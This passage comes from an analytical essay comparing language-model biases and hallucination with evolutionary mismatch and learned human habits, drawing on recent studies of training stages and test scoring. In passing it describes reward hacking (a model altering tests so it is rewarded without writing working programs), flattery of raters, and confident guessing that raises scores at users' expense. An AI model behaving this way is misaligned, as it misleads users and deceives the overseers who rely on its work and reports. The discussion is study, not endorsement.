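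OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show that the text is responsible. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, which makes architecture less likely to be the whole explanation. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues also used a fine-tuning method that adjusts far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning does, which may have kept the models closer to their pretrained state. The Llama 2 and Mistral versions were fully fine-tuned, but the researchers did not control how.

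### Habits that appear at different stages

Some developers now publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a bias appears. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses copies of Olmo-3-7B to study when favourite answers appear, a simpler kind of bias than anchoring. After instruction training, the model answered "Monarch" in all 30 attempts when asked to choose a random popular butterfly. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73 percent of attempts.

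They then put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. "Monarch" came back in 93 percent of these and 42 in only 13 percent. Vo and colleagues call a favourite "deep" if it survives this change and "shallow" if it does not. Across 4,442 questions, they counted how often the model had a favourite of either kind:

- After pretraining, it had one for 17.8 percent of the questions, and more than half of these were deep.
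- After instruction training the total was 35.8 percent.
- Preference training raised it to 46.2 percent.
- Reinforcement learning on graded tasks raised it to 51.5 percent.

Nearly all the growth was in shallow favourites, which rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent of questions, while deep ones rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent. So most favourites in the finished model appeared after pretraining, but most of the deep ones were probably there already. This is only a tendency, because even when a favourite was very deep, the model's top answer after instruction training matched the pretrained model's only 62 percent of the time.

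*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of a related pattern in models' estimates of people's perspectives. Post-trained versions gave much more uniform answers than the pretrained versions of the same models, but their average answer was further off.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examines a different habit with a later origin, a bias towards harmless options in the user's part of a conversation. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was flat through pretraining and instruction training, then jumped at preference training. In OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same sequence of stages, the bias stayed near its starting value throughout.

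The Instruct model's preference data ranked replies in conversations, while the Think model's compared strong and weak reasoning on reasoning tasks. The likely cause is therefore what the preferences were about, rather than preference training itself. In this case, the relevant environment is a particular set of judgments about how an assistant should behave, and the pretraining text had little direct effect on it.

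### Weighing the stages

Tooby and Cosmides's composite suits a language model better than any single stage of training, since no single stage accounts for every habit. The model's ancestral environment would then be all its stages of training together, each weighted by how much it changed the network's weights. But this definition gives the wrong answer even for the toy network that estimates distance from blur.

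That network has a single weight, *w*, which started at 60. Training on clear days moved it to 100. If the developers then train it only on foggy photographs, where every blur is doubled, the best value becomes 50, and *w* will reach it with enough training. The clear days moved the weight by 40 and the fog moved it by 50, so clear days make up 44 percent of the composite. But training on fog alone would have produced the same network.

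In the opposite order, *w* ends at 100. If the developers mix the two sets of photographs equally, the value with the lowest loss is

*w* = (1×100 + 2×200 + 2×100 + 4×200) / (1² + 2² + 2² + 4²) = 1500 / 25 = 60

The same photographs can therefore give *w* a value of 50, 60 or 100, depending on their order. If the fog training is short, *w* stops before it gets to 50. With a step size of 0.01, it is 90 after one step and about 55 after ten.

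The composite worked better for the food hoarders because their advantages and disadvantages multiply, so the result is the same whether the famine comes first or last. Order can matter in real evolution too, since new traits have to build on old structures, but the hoarding example has no equivalent of a later stage erasing an earlier one.

A language model has billions of weights, so later training need not erase what the model learned earlier. It may only change how often an existing ability or habit appears. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterward. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the earlier version solved all 29 at least once, and its success rate on a single attempt was 23.5 percent. Short training mostly made existing solutions more likely, although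 longer training modestly improved reasoning.

Measuring how much a network's weights changed would not reveal this, because a rare behaviour could become common after a small change, and behaviour could stay much the same after a large one.

Some habits also require two training stages. If fine-tuning brings out a tendency that pretraining created, as Itzhak and colleagues suggest, neither stage would produce the bias alone, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. A composite that weights each stage by how much it changes the network would leave out Karpathy's tests on users, which change no weights but influence which version people use.

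The training text also changes from one model to the next. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* points out that text written by models enters the training data of later ones. An answer that preference training made common in one model's output can therefore enter a later model's pretraining data.

The strict definition of the composite requires applying it to one trait at a time, and only this part of the idea holds for language models. The right environment for errors in decoding ciphers is the text and the prediction task, while for the bias towards harmless options it is preference data about conversations. Researchers can establish which environment is right for a trait by changing a training stage and checking whether the trait changes. Cross-tuning is a partial test of this kind, and no comparable experiment is possible with human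 evolution.

### Copied and adapted biases

Even when a bias comes from pretraining, it could have arisen in two ways. The model may have copied the bias by learning to predict the biased judgments people wrote. Or it may have adapted, developing a similar rule because its training posed a problem like the one that gave people the bias. Only an adapted rule was a good solution to a problem in the data, since a copied one accurately predicts what people write whether or not it ever helped anyone judge well.

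Binz and colleagues' networks are clear cases of adaptation. They learned from numbers alone, with no human judgments to copy, to rely on one cue or to weight all cues equally. GPT-4's errors with ciphers probably come from adaptation too. It decoded a sentence that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". People seldom publish badly decoded ciphers, so the model had few such errors to copy, but a preference for ordinary sentences is very useful in predicting text.

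The endowment effect is more likely to have been copied from human text. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 put a higher value on an item it supposedly owned than on an identical one it had just found. A language model owns nothing, so its training is very unlikely to have taught it to guard possessions. But it learned from a great deal of text by people who live with shops and prices, and presumably from very little by the isolated Hadza, who traded freely.

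The same reasoning applies to biases about mates, rivals and cheaters. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that current models train on synthetic challenges and human text, while our ancestors had to cooperate and compete with other people to reproduce. A model that overestimated women's interest in men would more likely have learned this from men's writing than from solving a problem of its own.

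Either route could produce anchoring. Suri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and human participants to think of a random number, say whether a bartender in Memphis owned more or fewer books than that number, and then estimate how many he owned.

| Random number | GPT-3.5's average estimate | People's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Between 10 and 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 106 | 81 |

GPT-3.5 may have learned anchoring from people's anchored estimates. It may also have learned it from ordinary conversation, where someone who asks whether a man owns more than 150 books usually has some reason to mention 150. A model whose estimates stay close to numbers already in the text would predict such conversation well, and its estimates could stay close to those numbers even when they are random. Suri and colleagues also conclude that if patterns in language are enough to produce such effects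 in a model, they may contribute to them in people.

*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on twelve classic problems, including the Linda problem and the four-card task, ten times each. The typical human error made up 37 percent of Claude 2's errors, the highest share of any model, compared with 33 percent for GPT-3.5 and 22 percent for GPT-4. Most of the other errors involved faulty logic or arithmetic, and a model often gave different answers to the same question. These results suggest that copying people's mistakes is not the main route by which models come to make errors.

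All these models are now several generations old, and their errors may be better evidence of weak reasoning than of where biases come from. A model that cannot follow a problem will make many kinds of mistakes, regardless of what it has copied. Tang and Kejriwal (2024) reviewed experiments from the same period in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*. They found that models showed framing effects (reacting differently to the same facts in different words), loss aversion and about a dozen other human biases, but lacked several more.

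Famous problems are also poor evidence of either route. Suri and colleagues report that in early tests ChatGPT consistently chose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem, but answered correctly the day after one of the researchers posted about it online. They suspect that further training on human feedback changed the answer. On a new problem of the same form, about a woman reading in a café, GPT-3.5 broke the conjunction rule in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 of 20 people. If they are right about the training, it corrected the answer to the Linda problem but left the general error in place.

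Newer models look less human on some of these tests. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on six biases from the question set that Itzhak and colleagues mostly used. Only anchoring went in the human direction. All seven models leaned the opposite way on framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and persisting with a failing plan, and availability had no clear effect. Because each bias had only five questions, only anchoring and the reversed framing effect were statistically reliable.

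Kraishan also found no sign that reasoning longer reduced these biases. But Bertolazzi and colleagues found that written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect in syllogisms. Training on graded tasks may explain the difference. A grader can check the answer to a syllogism, as with a mathematics problem, but usually can't check a manager's choice of budget, so this training may do little to improve budget choices.

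A model that simply copied people's judgments would show the same framing bias they do, not the reverse. But the training text also includes psychology textbooks and articles that describe framing as a mistake, and a model could have learned from them to overcorrect. Raters who reward cautious, balanced answers might also produce the reversal. Testing copies of a model saved after each training stage on the framing questions would show whether the reversal was present before raters saw its answers.

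## Whether mismatch in people and in models is the same kind of failure

If a model copied a bias from human text, the bias is evidence only of what the text contained. To tell whether people and models fail in the same way, we need cases where a rule was adapted to one set of conditions and then applied under another. The table compares how such rules arise.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
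| What selects | Differences in how many offspring survive | A loss or reward, calculated on examples that developers chose |
| What it selects | Genes | Weights |
| What the next holder receives | Genes, plus whatever older people teach | An exact copy of the weights |
| What the holder learns later | Most skills and knowledge, over decades | Whatever the current conversation contains, with no change to the weights |
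| What changes in the surroundings | Food, media, markets, medicine | Users' requests, tools, tasks |

In both people and models, a rule spreads or survives because it worked in the past, and the surroundings later change. Critics of the comparison object that people inherit much less than a copied model does and learn much more afterwards.

### Fitting the past without foresight

Neither natural selection nor training has foresight. For a trait such as height, a standard equation in genetics gives the change in a population's average over one generation:

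Δ*z* = *G* × (slope of ln *W*)

Here *z* is the average height, *W* is the population's average fitness, and *G* is the heritable variation in height. Gradient descent changes a weight by

Δ*w* = −(step size) × (slope of *L*)

where *L* is the loss. A population climbs the slope of fitness and a network descends the slope of loss, and in both equations the slope depends only on present conditions. The resemblance is approximate. *G* can shrink as selection uses up the variation, for example, whereas developers set the step size themselves.

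Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, used machine learning theory to predict what evolution would do. They simulated a network of genes that raise or lower one another's activity until they settle into a pattern, which determines the form of an imaginary insect. The insect has four parts, such as antennae and forewings, and the full set of targets was eight combinations of these parts. They let the network evolve towards three of the eight targets in turn, then looked at which insects it tended to produce from random starting points.

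The results depended on how often the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the network produced a single compromise insect that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three and, less often, three other targets it had never been exposed to.

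A compromise can match a set of targets better on average than a specialist does. Suppose the targets are 110, 101 and 011, where each digit stands for the presence or absence of a part. An insect of type 111 matches two digits of every target. An insect of type 110 matches all three digits of its own target but only one digit of each of the others, an average of 1.67. The compromise, 111, has the higher average, although it is not the best insect for any of the targets. The toy network that trained equally on clear and foggy photographs similarly ended up with a weight that was wrong for both.

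The simulated genes could also overfit. As evolution continued, their fit to the three past targets kept improving, while their fit to the full set of eight improved at first and then got worse. Machine-learning researchers reduce overfitting by adding noise to the training data or penalizing complexity, so Kouvaris and colleagues tried both. For the penalty, they defined fitness as

*f* = *b* − λ*c*

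where *b* measures how well the insect matches the current target, *c* is the average size of the connections between genes, and λ sets how much the connections count against it. Noise in the targets only delayed the overfitting. With a penalty that removed weak connections altogether, the network came to produce all eight targets, five of which it had never met. If the penalty was too heavy, it learned nothing.

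Selection achieved this without foresight, since a mutation survived only if it raised fitness at the time. It worked because the future targets were new combinations of parts of past targets. A beer bottle is not a new combination of things from a jewel beetle's past, and no penalty on complexity would have prepared the beetle for it.

Kouvaris and colleagues conclude that evolution and learning follow the same algorithmic principles. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, calls the link "much more than a superficial analogy". The successful predictions support this conclusion, but only for simulated gene networks, which Kouvaris and colleagues chose partly for their resemblance to artificial neural networks. The results do not show how closely evolution in real animals follows the same principles.

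Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, extend the comparison to the brain. They call it "direct fit" when a system adjusts a huge number of parameters to a huge number of examples without working out the rule behind them. Such a system handles new cases well if they fall within the range of those examples and badly if they fall outside it. The brain has ample capacity for direct fit, since a cubic millimetre of cortex contains roughly 50,000 neurons with perhaps 6,000 adjustable connections each, or about 300 million connections in all. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* offers some support, with simulations in which direct fit was a workable way of learning to see.

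Hasson and colleagues' main example is face recognition. A network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people could recognize people it had never seen before. They argue that if the training pictures had included no East Asian faces, the network would have shown the "other-race effect", the difficulty people have in telling apart faces from other ethnic groups. They note that a person knows only about 5,000 faces, and predict that a network trained on that many would perform more like a person.

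This looks like the same failure in people and networks. But people presumably see a narrow range of faces because of who they have spent time with, so the example compares training with upbringing. It provides little evidence about whether training resembles natural selection.

### The fresh-learner objection

Upbringing is central to the best-known objection to the evolutionary comparison. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) responds to writers who expect AI systems to go through a sudden jump in ability, as humans did, and to stop behaving as they were trained to. He argues, in part, that human mismatch is not a distribution shift in the machine-learning sense. A deployed model has finished training and then receives new inputs. People today learn in the modern environment from birth, rather than learning in the ancestral one and then moving, so Pope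 regards ancestral and modern humans as different "training runs".

A little notation makes the difference clear. Let θ(*g*, *E*) be the brain that develops from genome *g* in environment *E*. When we compare ancestral with modern humans, we compare

θ(*g*, A) acting in A with θ(*g*, B) acting in B

For a model there is no genome to write down, and both sides have the same training:

θ(A) acting in A with θ(A) acting in B

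The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how much of a trait is learned. A newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the light of a beach house before it has learned anything. Its brain would be nearly the same if it had hatched on a dark beach, so θ(*g*, A) and θ(*g*, B) are almost identical. The turtle is therefore in the same position as the deployed model, and the insects that lay eggs on solar panels probably are too.

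At the other extreme, the endowment effect among the Hadza varied with people's contact with outsiders and not with their ancestry, so comparing the two groups is like comparing two training runs. Most of the biases that psychologists study in adults could be like this, and for any that are, natural selection is a poor analogy for what happens when developers deploy a system.

The taste for sugar falls between these extremes. People are born liking sweetness, but nobody craves ice cream before tasting it. A child who eats some and enjoys it becomes more likely to eat it again. Her learning has worked normally, but the reward is at fault because sweetness no longer indicates that a food is good for her. She has not carried a habit from one environment into another.

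The nearest parallel in AI is therefore a system whose reward becomes unreliable during training. Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. While the model is weak, passing the tests is good evidence that a program works. Once the model can alter the tests, it can earn the reward without writing a working program. Like the child, it learns to do what is rewarded, and it may fail users even if deployment is no different from training.

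One reply to Pope is that language models also learn on two levels. Training sets the weights, and the model then adapts to the text of each conversation, much as a person adapts to the world she is born into. When the conversation ends, what the model picked up is lost unless someone stores it, and the next conversation starts from the same weights. Binz and colleagues designed their meta-learned networks to learn on these two levels.

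The reply shows that a deployed model is not simply a fixed rule, but the balance between the two levels of learning is very different in models and in people. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection takes a single step. A language model does nearly all its learning before deployment, from trillions of words of text, and a conversation adds perhaps a few thousand more. A model is therefore more likely than a person to bring old habits to a new situation, and has less opportunity to replace them.

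### Genomes, goals and second attempts

People inherit so little partly because a genome is small. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store two bits each, or 6 billion bits in total. Hasson and colleagues put the number of synapses in the brain at over 100 trillion, which is more than 16,000 for every bit. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* explains that an animal's genes describe rules of development that build its synapses, rather than listing each one. Training, by contrast, adjusts each weight of a network directly.

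*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a post by peralice on the forum LessWrong, argues from this difference that no genome could ensure that every adult, whatever her upbringing, cares above all about something as abstract as spreading her genes. It concludes that natural selection's failure to produce such people is very weak evidence about training, which can shape the finished "brain". That failure might be good evidence if developers chose only a network's architecture and a few settings, but nobody builds AI that way.

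The post also objects that evolution has no goals, so people cannot have departed from them. This is true but, as the post recognizes, easy to answer. Gradient descent has no goals either. A defender of the comparison can say, without attributing a goal to evolution, that selection favoured traits that led to more surviving offspring and that people today often choose to have few children or none.

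Unlike evolution, developers have goals and can act on them. *The Standard Analogy* (2024), by Zack Davis, presents the dispute as a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about AI, and Doomimir, who is not. Simplicia argues that natural selection gives very sparse feedback, namely how many copies of a gene survive. Developers can give feedback on billions of examples and control the model's learning environment. They can also test a model, find a fault and train it again. Pope points out that evolution does not intervene when an individual starts learning the wrong thing.

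Doomimir answers with examples from breeding, where people choose the selection criterion. Experimenters who selected insects for small groups got insects that ate larvae rather than insects that laid fewer eggs. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. Simplicia replies that anyone who thought carefully about the selection pressures could have foreseen this. Perhaps so, but the breeders evidently did not, and a neural network has many more ways to satisfy a criterion than a hen does.

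More feedback also helps only if the examples distinguish the intended rule from the alternatives. In the pictures of stars and moons, a billion more examples with the same arrangement would not have taught the network to use shape. Unlike evolution, developers can notice this problem if they think to look for it, and add pictures with a different arrangement.

### Whether direct evidence makes the analogy unnecessary

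The strongest claim in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is that the analogy with evolution has become obsolete. On this view, evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005 to how AI systems would behave in new conditions, but researchers can now train systems and observe what they do. Similarly, someone who knows nothing else about the next war might guess that it will have fewer than a million casualties, because most wars do. It would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine that way, because even poor evidence about that war is worth far more than the average of all wars.

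This is persuasive wherever researchers have run the experiment. They can predict whether an image classifier will recognize a cow on a beach without knowing anything about turtles. It is less persuasive for systems nobody has built or situations nobody has tested, although evolution is not a strong guide to those either.

Direct evidence can also change quickly. In January 2026, the post cited models that converse intelligently with little or no sign of pursuing goals as a reason to doubt comparisons with animals. The break-in at Hugging Face that July is hard to describe without mentioning goals. The break-in weakens the post's example but supports its method, since the new evidence came from observing AI systems and not from studying evolution.

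A reader commenting on the post gives a different reply, that the underlying argument never needed evolution. If an optimizer adjusts a system with many parameters until its loss is low, the low loss does not show how the system achieves it, so we cannot be confident about what the system will do in new conditions without studying it further. The reader counts evolution as one piece of evidence for this argument, perhaps the central one.

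A network with two weights is enough to prove the point. Let its output be

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

In training, the two cues *x*₁ and *x*₂ always have the same value, and the right answer is that value, so any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss. Because the cues are equal, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5. If they start at 0.6 and 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. When *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0 in use, the first network outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.8, although both reached zero loss in training.

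The abstract argument correctly shows that training does not determine behaviour in new conditions, but it does not show that the behaviour will be bad. To predict that a particular network will output 0.8, one has to know its initial weights.

Natural selection provides a real case in which a process that selected for one thing produced minds that pursue other things. Peralice agrees that such a divergence is possible but denies that evolution shows anything stronger. That seems about right, because one case shows that something can happen but gives almost no information about how often it does, particularly when the process differs from training in so many respects.

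It is also debatable how far people have diverged from what selection favoured. Peralice notes that most people want there to be future people much like themselves, and suspects that a stronger drive to reproduce might not have led to a larger population. Another commenter replies that people have many more children than chance would produce, but far fewer than they could. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia suggests describing what selection favoured in more detail: finding mates and food, making allies and avoiding disease. People still care about all of these. An observer of early humans could probably have predicted that their descendants would like sex and sugar, and would not have expected them to care about gene frequencies. So people seem to have diverged more if the standard is the number of descendants than if it is the activities that used to produce them.

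### Kind and wicked learning environments

Pope thinks that learning within a lifetime is more informative about AI than evolution is, although he adds that this is a very low bar. The comparison between AI and lifetime learning is worth testing separately, because it involves a single learner who acquires a habit in one place and uses it in another, which the comparison with evolution lacks.

A woman who grew up in Britain has learned to look right first when she steps off the kerb. On her first day in Paris, she looks right, sees nothing, and steps in front of a car coming from the left. In the earlier notation, this is θ(*g*, A) acting in B. It resembles a deployed model much more closely than the mismatch between ancestral and modern humans does, because her habit comes from her own experience with traffic and not from her ancestors'.

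The psychologist Robin Hogarth studied when people can trust their experience. He called a learning environment "kind" if it gives people accurate feedback on their judgments, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. In later work with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, he described the difference in terms of two settings, one where people acquire information and one where they apply it. The environment is kind if the settings match closely, and wicked if they don't. British streets are a kind environment for someone who stays in Britain, but a wicked one for someone about to move to Paris, where traffic drives on the right.

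This is close to the idea of distribution shift, but it also covers failures that occur without a change of environment. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before patients had symptoms. He felt patients' tongues, going from bed to bed without washing his hands, and infected many of them. Because they then developed typhoid, each case seemed to confirm his skill, and he could have worked in the same ward for decades without discovering his mistake.

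Missing feedback can be just as misleading. If 90 percent of the companies a bank consultant approves repay their loans, she may credit the cue she used to choose them, but she doesn't find out whether the companies she turned down would have repaid as often.

Models can have both problems. The pneumonia classifier that recognized hospitals resembles the pedestrian, because it learned from X-rays that did not match those it would later receive. A model that learns to flatter its raters has a problem more like the physician's, because their approval is a poor measure of whether its answers are right. Testing it with more of the same raters would not reveal the fault. Hogarth's distinction therefore helps locate a failure, but it does not explain why a learner picks one cue when several would fit.

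### Which predictions each comparison gets right

The two comparisons lead to different predictions about some of the findings on models. The prediction from natural selection depends on what an inherited response would do, while the prediction from habits depends on what a person would do after learning in one setting and moving to another.

| Finding about models | Natural selection | A person's learned habits |
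|---|---|---|
| They go on following a cue that no longer works | Fits, as with beetles and bottles | Fits, as with the pedestrian in Paris |
| More varied training can help in new conditions | Fits the simulated gene networks | Fits: someone who has lived in both countries is more likely to check both ways |
| Later training can undo what earlier training taught | Fits only over many generations | Fits, since people can relearn |
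| GPT-3.5 overvalued an item it supposedly owned | Does not fit, since it never had possessions to guard | Fits, since people pick up attitudes from others |
| Mistakes in use do not change the weights | Fits an animal whose response is unlearned | Does not fit, since people usually learn from a near miss |
| Newer models leaned the opposite way from people on framing | Does not fit | Does not fit |

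The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin support both comparisons equally, so goal misgeneralization cannot show which is better. The copied endowment effect is more informative, because natural selection can explain a bias only if the bias, or something connected with it, once affected reproduction, whereas a person can acquire a bias by growing up among people who have it.

Learned habits are therefore the better comparison for how a model gets its rules, but a worse guide to what happens after deployment. The pedestrian will probably look left by the end of her first week in Paris. A model with fixed weights can use a correction in its prompt, but it won't retain that correction for later conversations unless it is supplied again. The turtle is the better comparison for these repeated failures, because an individual turtle doesn't change its response, although the population may change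 over generations.

Neither comparison predicts the reversed framing effect. If people's habits or genes influence a model at all, they should make it respond to framing as people do. Kraishan found the reversal by asking the models the questions.

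## When a model's heuristic counts as an error, and what corrects it

Calling a model's habit an error requires a standard, just as it does for a person's habit. At least four are available: the training objective, the developer's stated intention, the user's interest, and truth or logic.

One answer shows that they can conflict. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn. The table uses a ranking from OpenAI, where Kalai works, for the developer's intention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that ranking as a correct answer first, then no answer, then a wrong one.

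| Standard | Verdict on "15 June" |
|---|---|
| Training objective | No error if the model had no better information: a date is a likely continuation of the text, and on many tests a wrong guess scores the same as a blank |
| Developer's stated intention | An error by OpenAI's ranking, which puts it below "I don't know" |
| User's interest | An error for this user, but not for someone filling in a quiz that has no penalty for wrong answers |
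| Truth | An error, because the date is false |

Truth isn't a sufficient standard, because a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never say anything false but would be useless.

Pretraining can favour false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Sentences about birthdays usually contain dates, so a good predictor of text produces a date even for a birthday it has not seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer the unseen ones, and the share that appears only once in the text is a good estimate of how many those are. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a well-calibrated model (one whose probabilities match actual frequencies) should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

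An earlier version of this theory counted anything the source of the training documents could contain as a fact, so it did not separate truth from the training text (*Innovation*, 2026). By that definition, a model makes no mistake when it accurately repeats a popular misconception.

### Guessing on a test

Post-training reduces false answers, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining, however small *p* is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way. The tenth could still give "I don't know" a lower score than a reply that contained some falsehoods.

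A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, and one with a 90 percent chance gains 0.6. This is the beetles' threshold, *L*/(*G* + *L*), with a gain of 1.

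If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, the less reliable model can score higher. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Guessing is a well-adapted heuristic on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Ecological rationality does not justify it elsewhere, because most users aren't testing the model. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for may do little harm, but a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. Guessing can improve a model's score at the user's expense, much as a trait can help genes spread while harming the person who carries them.

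A mismatch can arise even when the questions are exactly the same in the test and in use, if the consequences of a wrong answer change, as they did for the walker after the invention of antivenom. A developer who checked for distribution shift by comparing test questions with users' questions could find none and still release a model that guesses too much.

### Other causes of guessing

Kalai and colleagues show that guessing maximizes the score, but not that the scoring causes models to guess. Test scores mostly influence a model indirectly, through the data, designs and training methods that developers choose. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their 2025 paper names two contributing factors, missing knowledge and the reward for answering anyway, but does not separate them experimentally. The 2026 paper presents its experiments as a complement to the theory,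 not a correction.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Preference training could therefore also teach a model to sound sure, even if every test penalized errors.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) provides some evidence on this from four families of small open models, saved after successive stages of training. On multiple-choice questions, preference training increased the models' overconfidence by about 9 percentage points and hardly changed their accuracy. Yet on short factual questions with a penalty for errors, the models scored better after preference training than before. Preference training therefore made the models more overconfident in one sense without making their decisions about whether to answer worse overall.

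### Whether a model has a function of its own

Some philosophers look for a standard of error in the system's history. On their view, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection kept it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood. A function supplies a standard that does not depend on anybody's wishes. If selection favoured a state in toads because it helped them catch flies, a toad that snaps at a pellet has made an error by that standard.

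*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this to language models and argues that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss during training. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly ties function to whatever stabilized a model's behaviour in the past. For most models, that includes next-word prediction and often a reward based on people's preferences.

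Others doubt that this is enough. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says it is unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, and argues that predicting text is not enough to give a model standards that concern the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that training selects how a model processes its inputs, but also finds little sign that pretraining gives the model a function that concerns the world. If a model's only function is to continue text plausibly, the answer "15 June" fulfils that function.

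Post-training on graded answers is a better candidate for giving a model's guessing habit the function of producing true answers. If a grader checks answers against the facts, the truth of those answers helps to explain why training kept the weights that produced them. A wrong guess would then resemble a male beetle's approach to a bottle, which is a failure of a habit that persists because it sometimes succeeds. If raters rewarded confidence instead, the habit's function would be to satisfy raters, and a confident falsehood could do that.

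*Making AI Intelligible* also describes a standard objection to such theories. Under them, a creature with no history of selection would have no functions, even if it were otherwise just like an evolved one. The same would be true of a copy of a model's weights produced by chance, but its invented birthdays would mislead people as badly as the original's. Function therefore matters for whether a model's internal states are about the world, but we only need to know what the user wanted to decide whether a guess fails them.

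### Recasting the problem

If a model does badly because a problem is presented in an unfamiliar form, the easiest correction is to restate it in a familiar one. Presenting information as natural frequencies helps people solve Bayesian problems, but there seems to be little comparable evidence for language models.

*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases, or Phobias in Bayesian Reasoning?* (2025) tested Gemini and ChatGPT on a puzzle about a hidden card, with instructions to use natural frequencies. Both reached the right conclusion, but Gemini's argument was wrong and still used percentages in places. ChatGPT solved the puzzle with Bayes' theorem before solving it again with 1,000 imagined cases, so it evidently did not need natural frequencies. A single puzzle also can't provide a success rate. *CogBias* (2026) states that natural frequencies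 reduce base-rate neglect in language models, but it credits this claim to an earlier paper and gives no figures for it.

Models may not neglect the base rate as people do. When *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave early chatbots a version of the breast-screening problem, some answers applied Bayes' theorem correctly and others just repeated the base rate of the disease. Using counts instead of percentages helps people take the base rate into account, so it might not help a model that already relies on it too much. A proper test would test models with and without written reasoning on new problems in both formats, since a model that reasons at length can convert the percentages itself.

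### Changing the scoring

A different scoring rule can change which systems developers prefer. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on four leading models of 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each error lost a point, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

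Some tests, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS, already take abstention into account, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates systems that look up documents before answering. It deducts four points for an error, so answering raises a system's expected score only when its confidence is above 80 percent. The paper does not tell the systems about the penalty, because it measures how they behave for ordinary users.

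Kalai and colleagues instead propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain when errors matter. The four models they tested did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

Moon's smaller models hardly responded to the penalty. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line to the prompt that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The threshold also made little difference when the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was correct. A high abstention rate can therefore be a reaction to the prompt's wording, so it is weak evidence of whether a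 model is weighing the risk of error.

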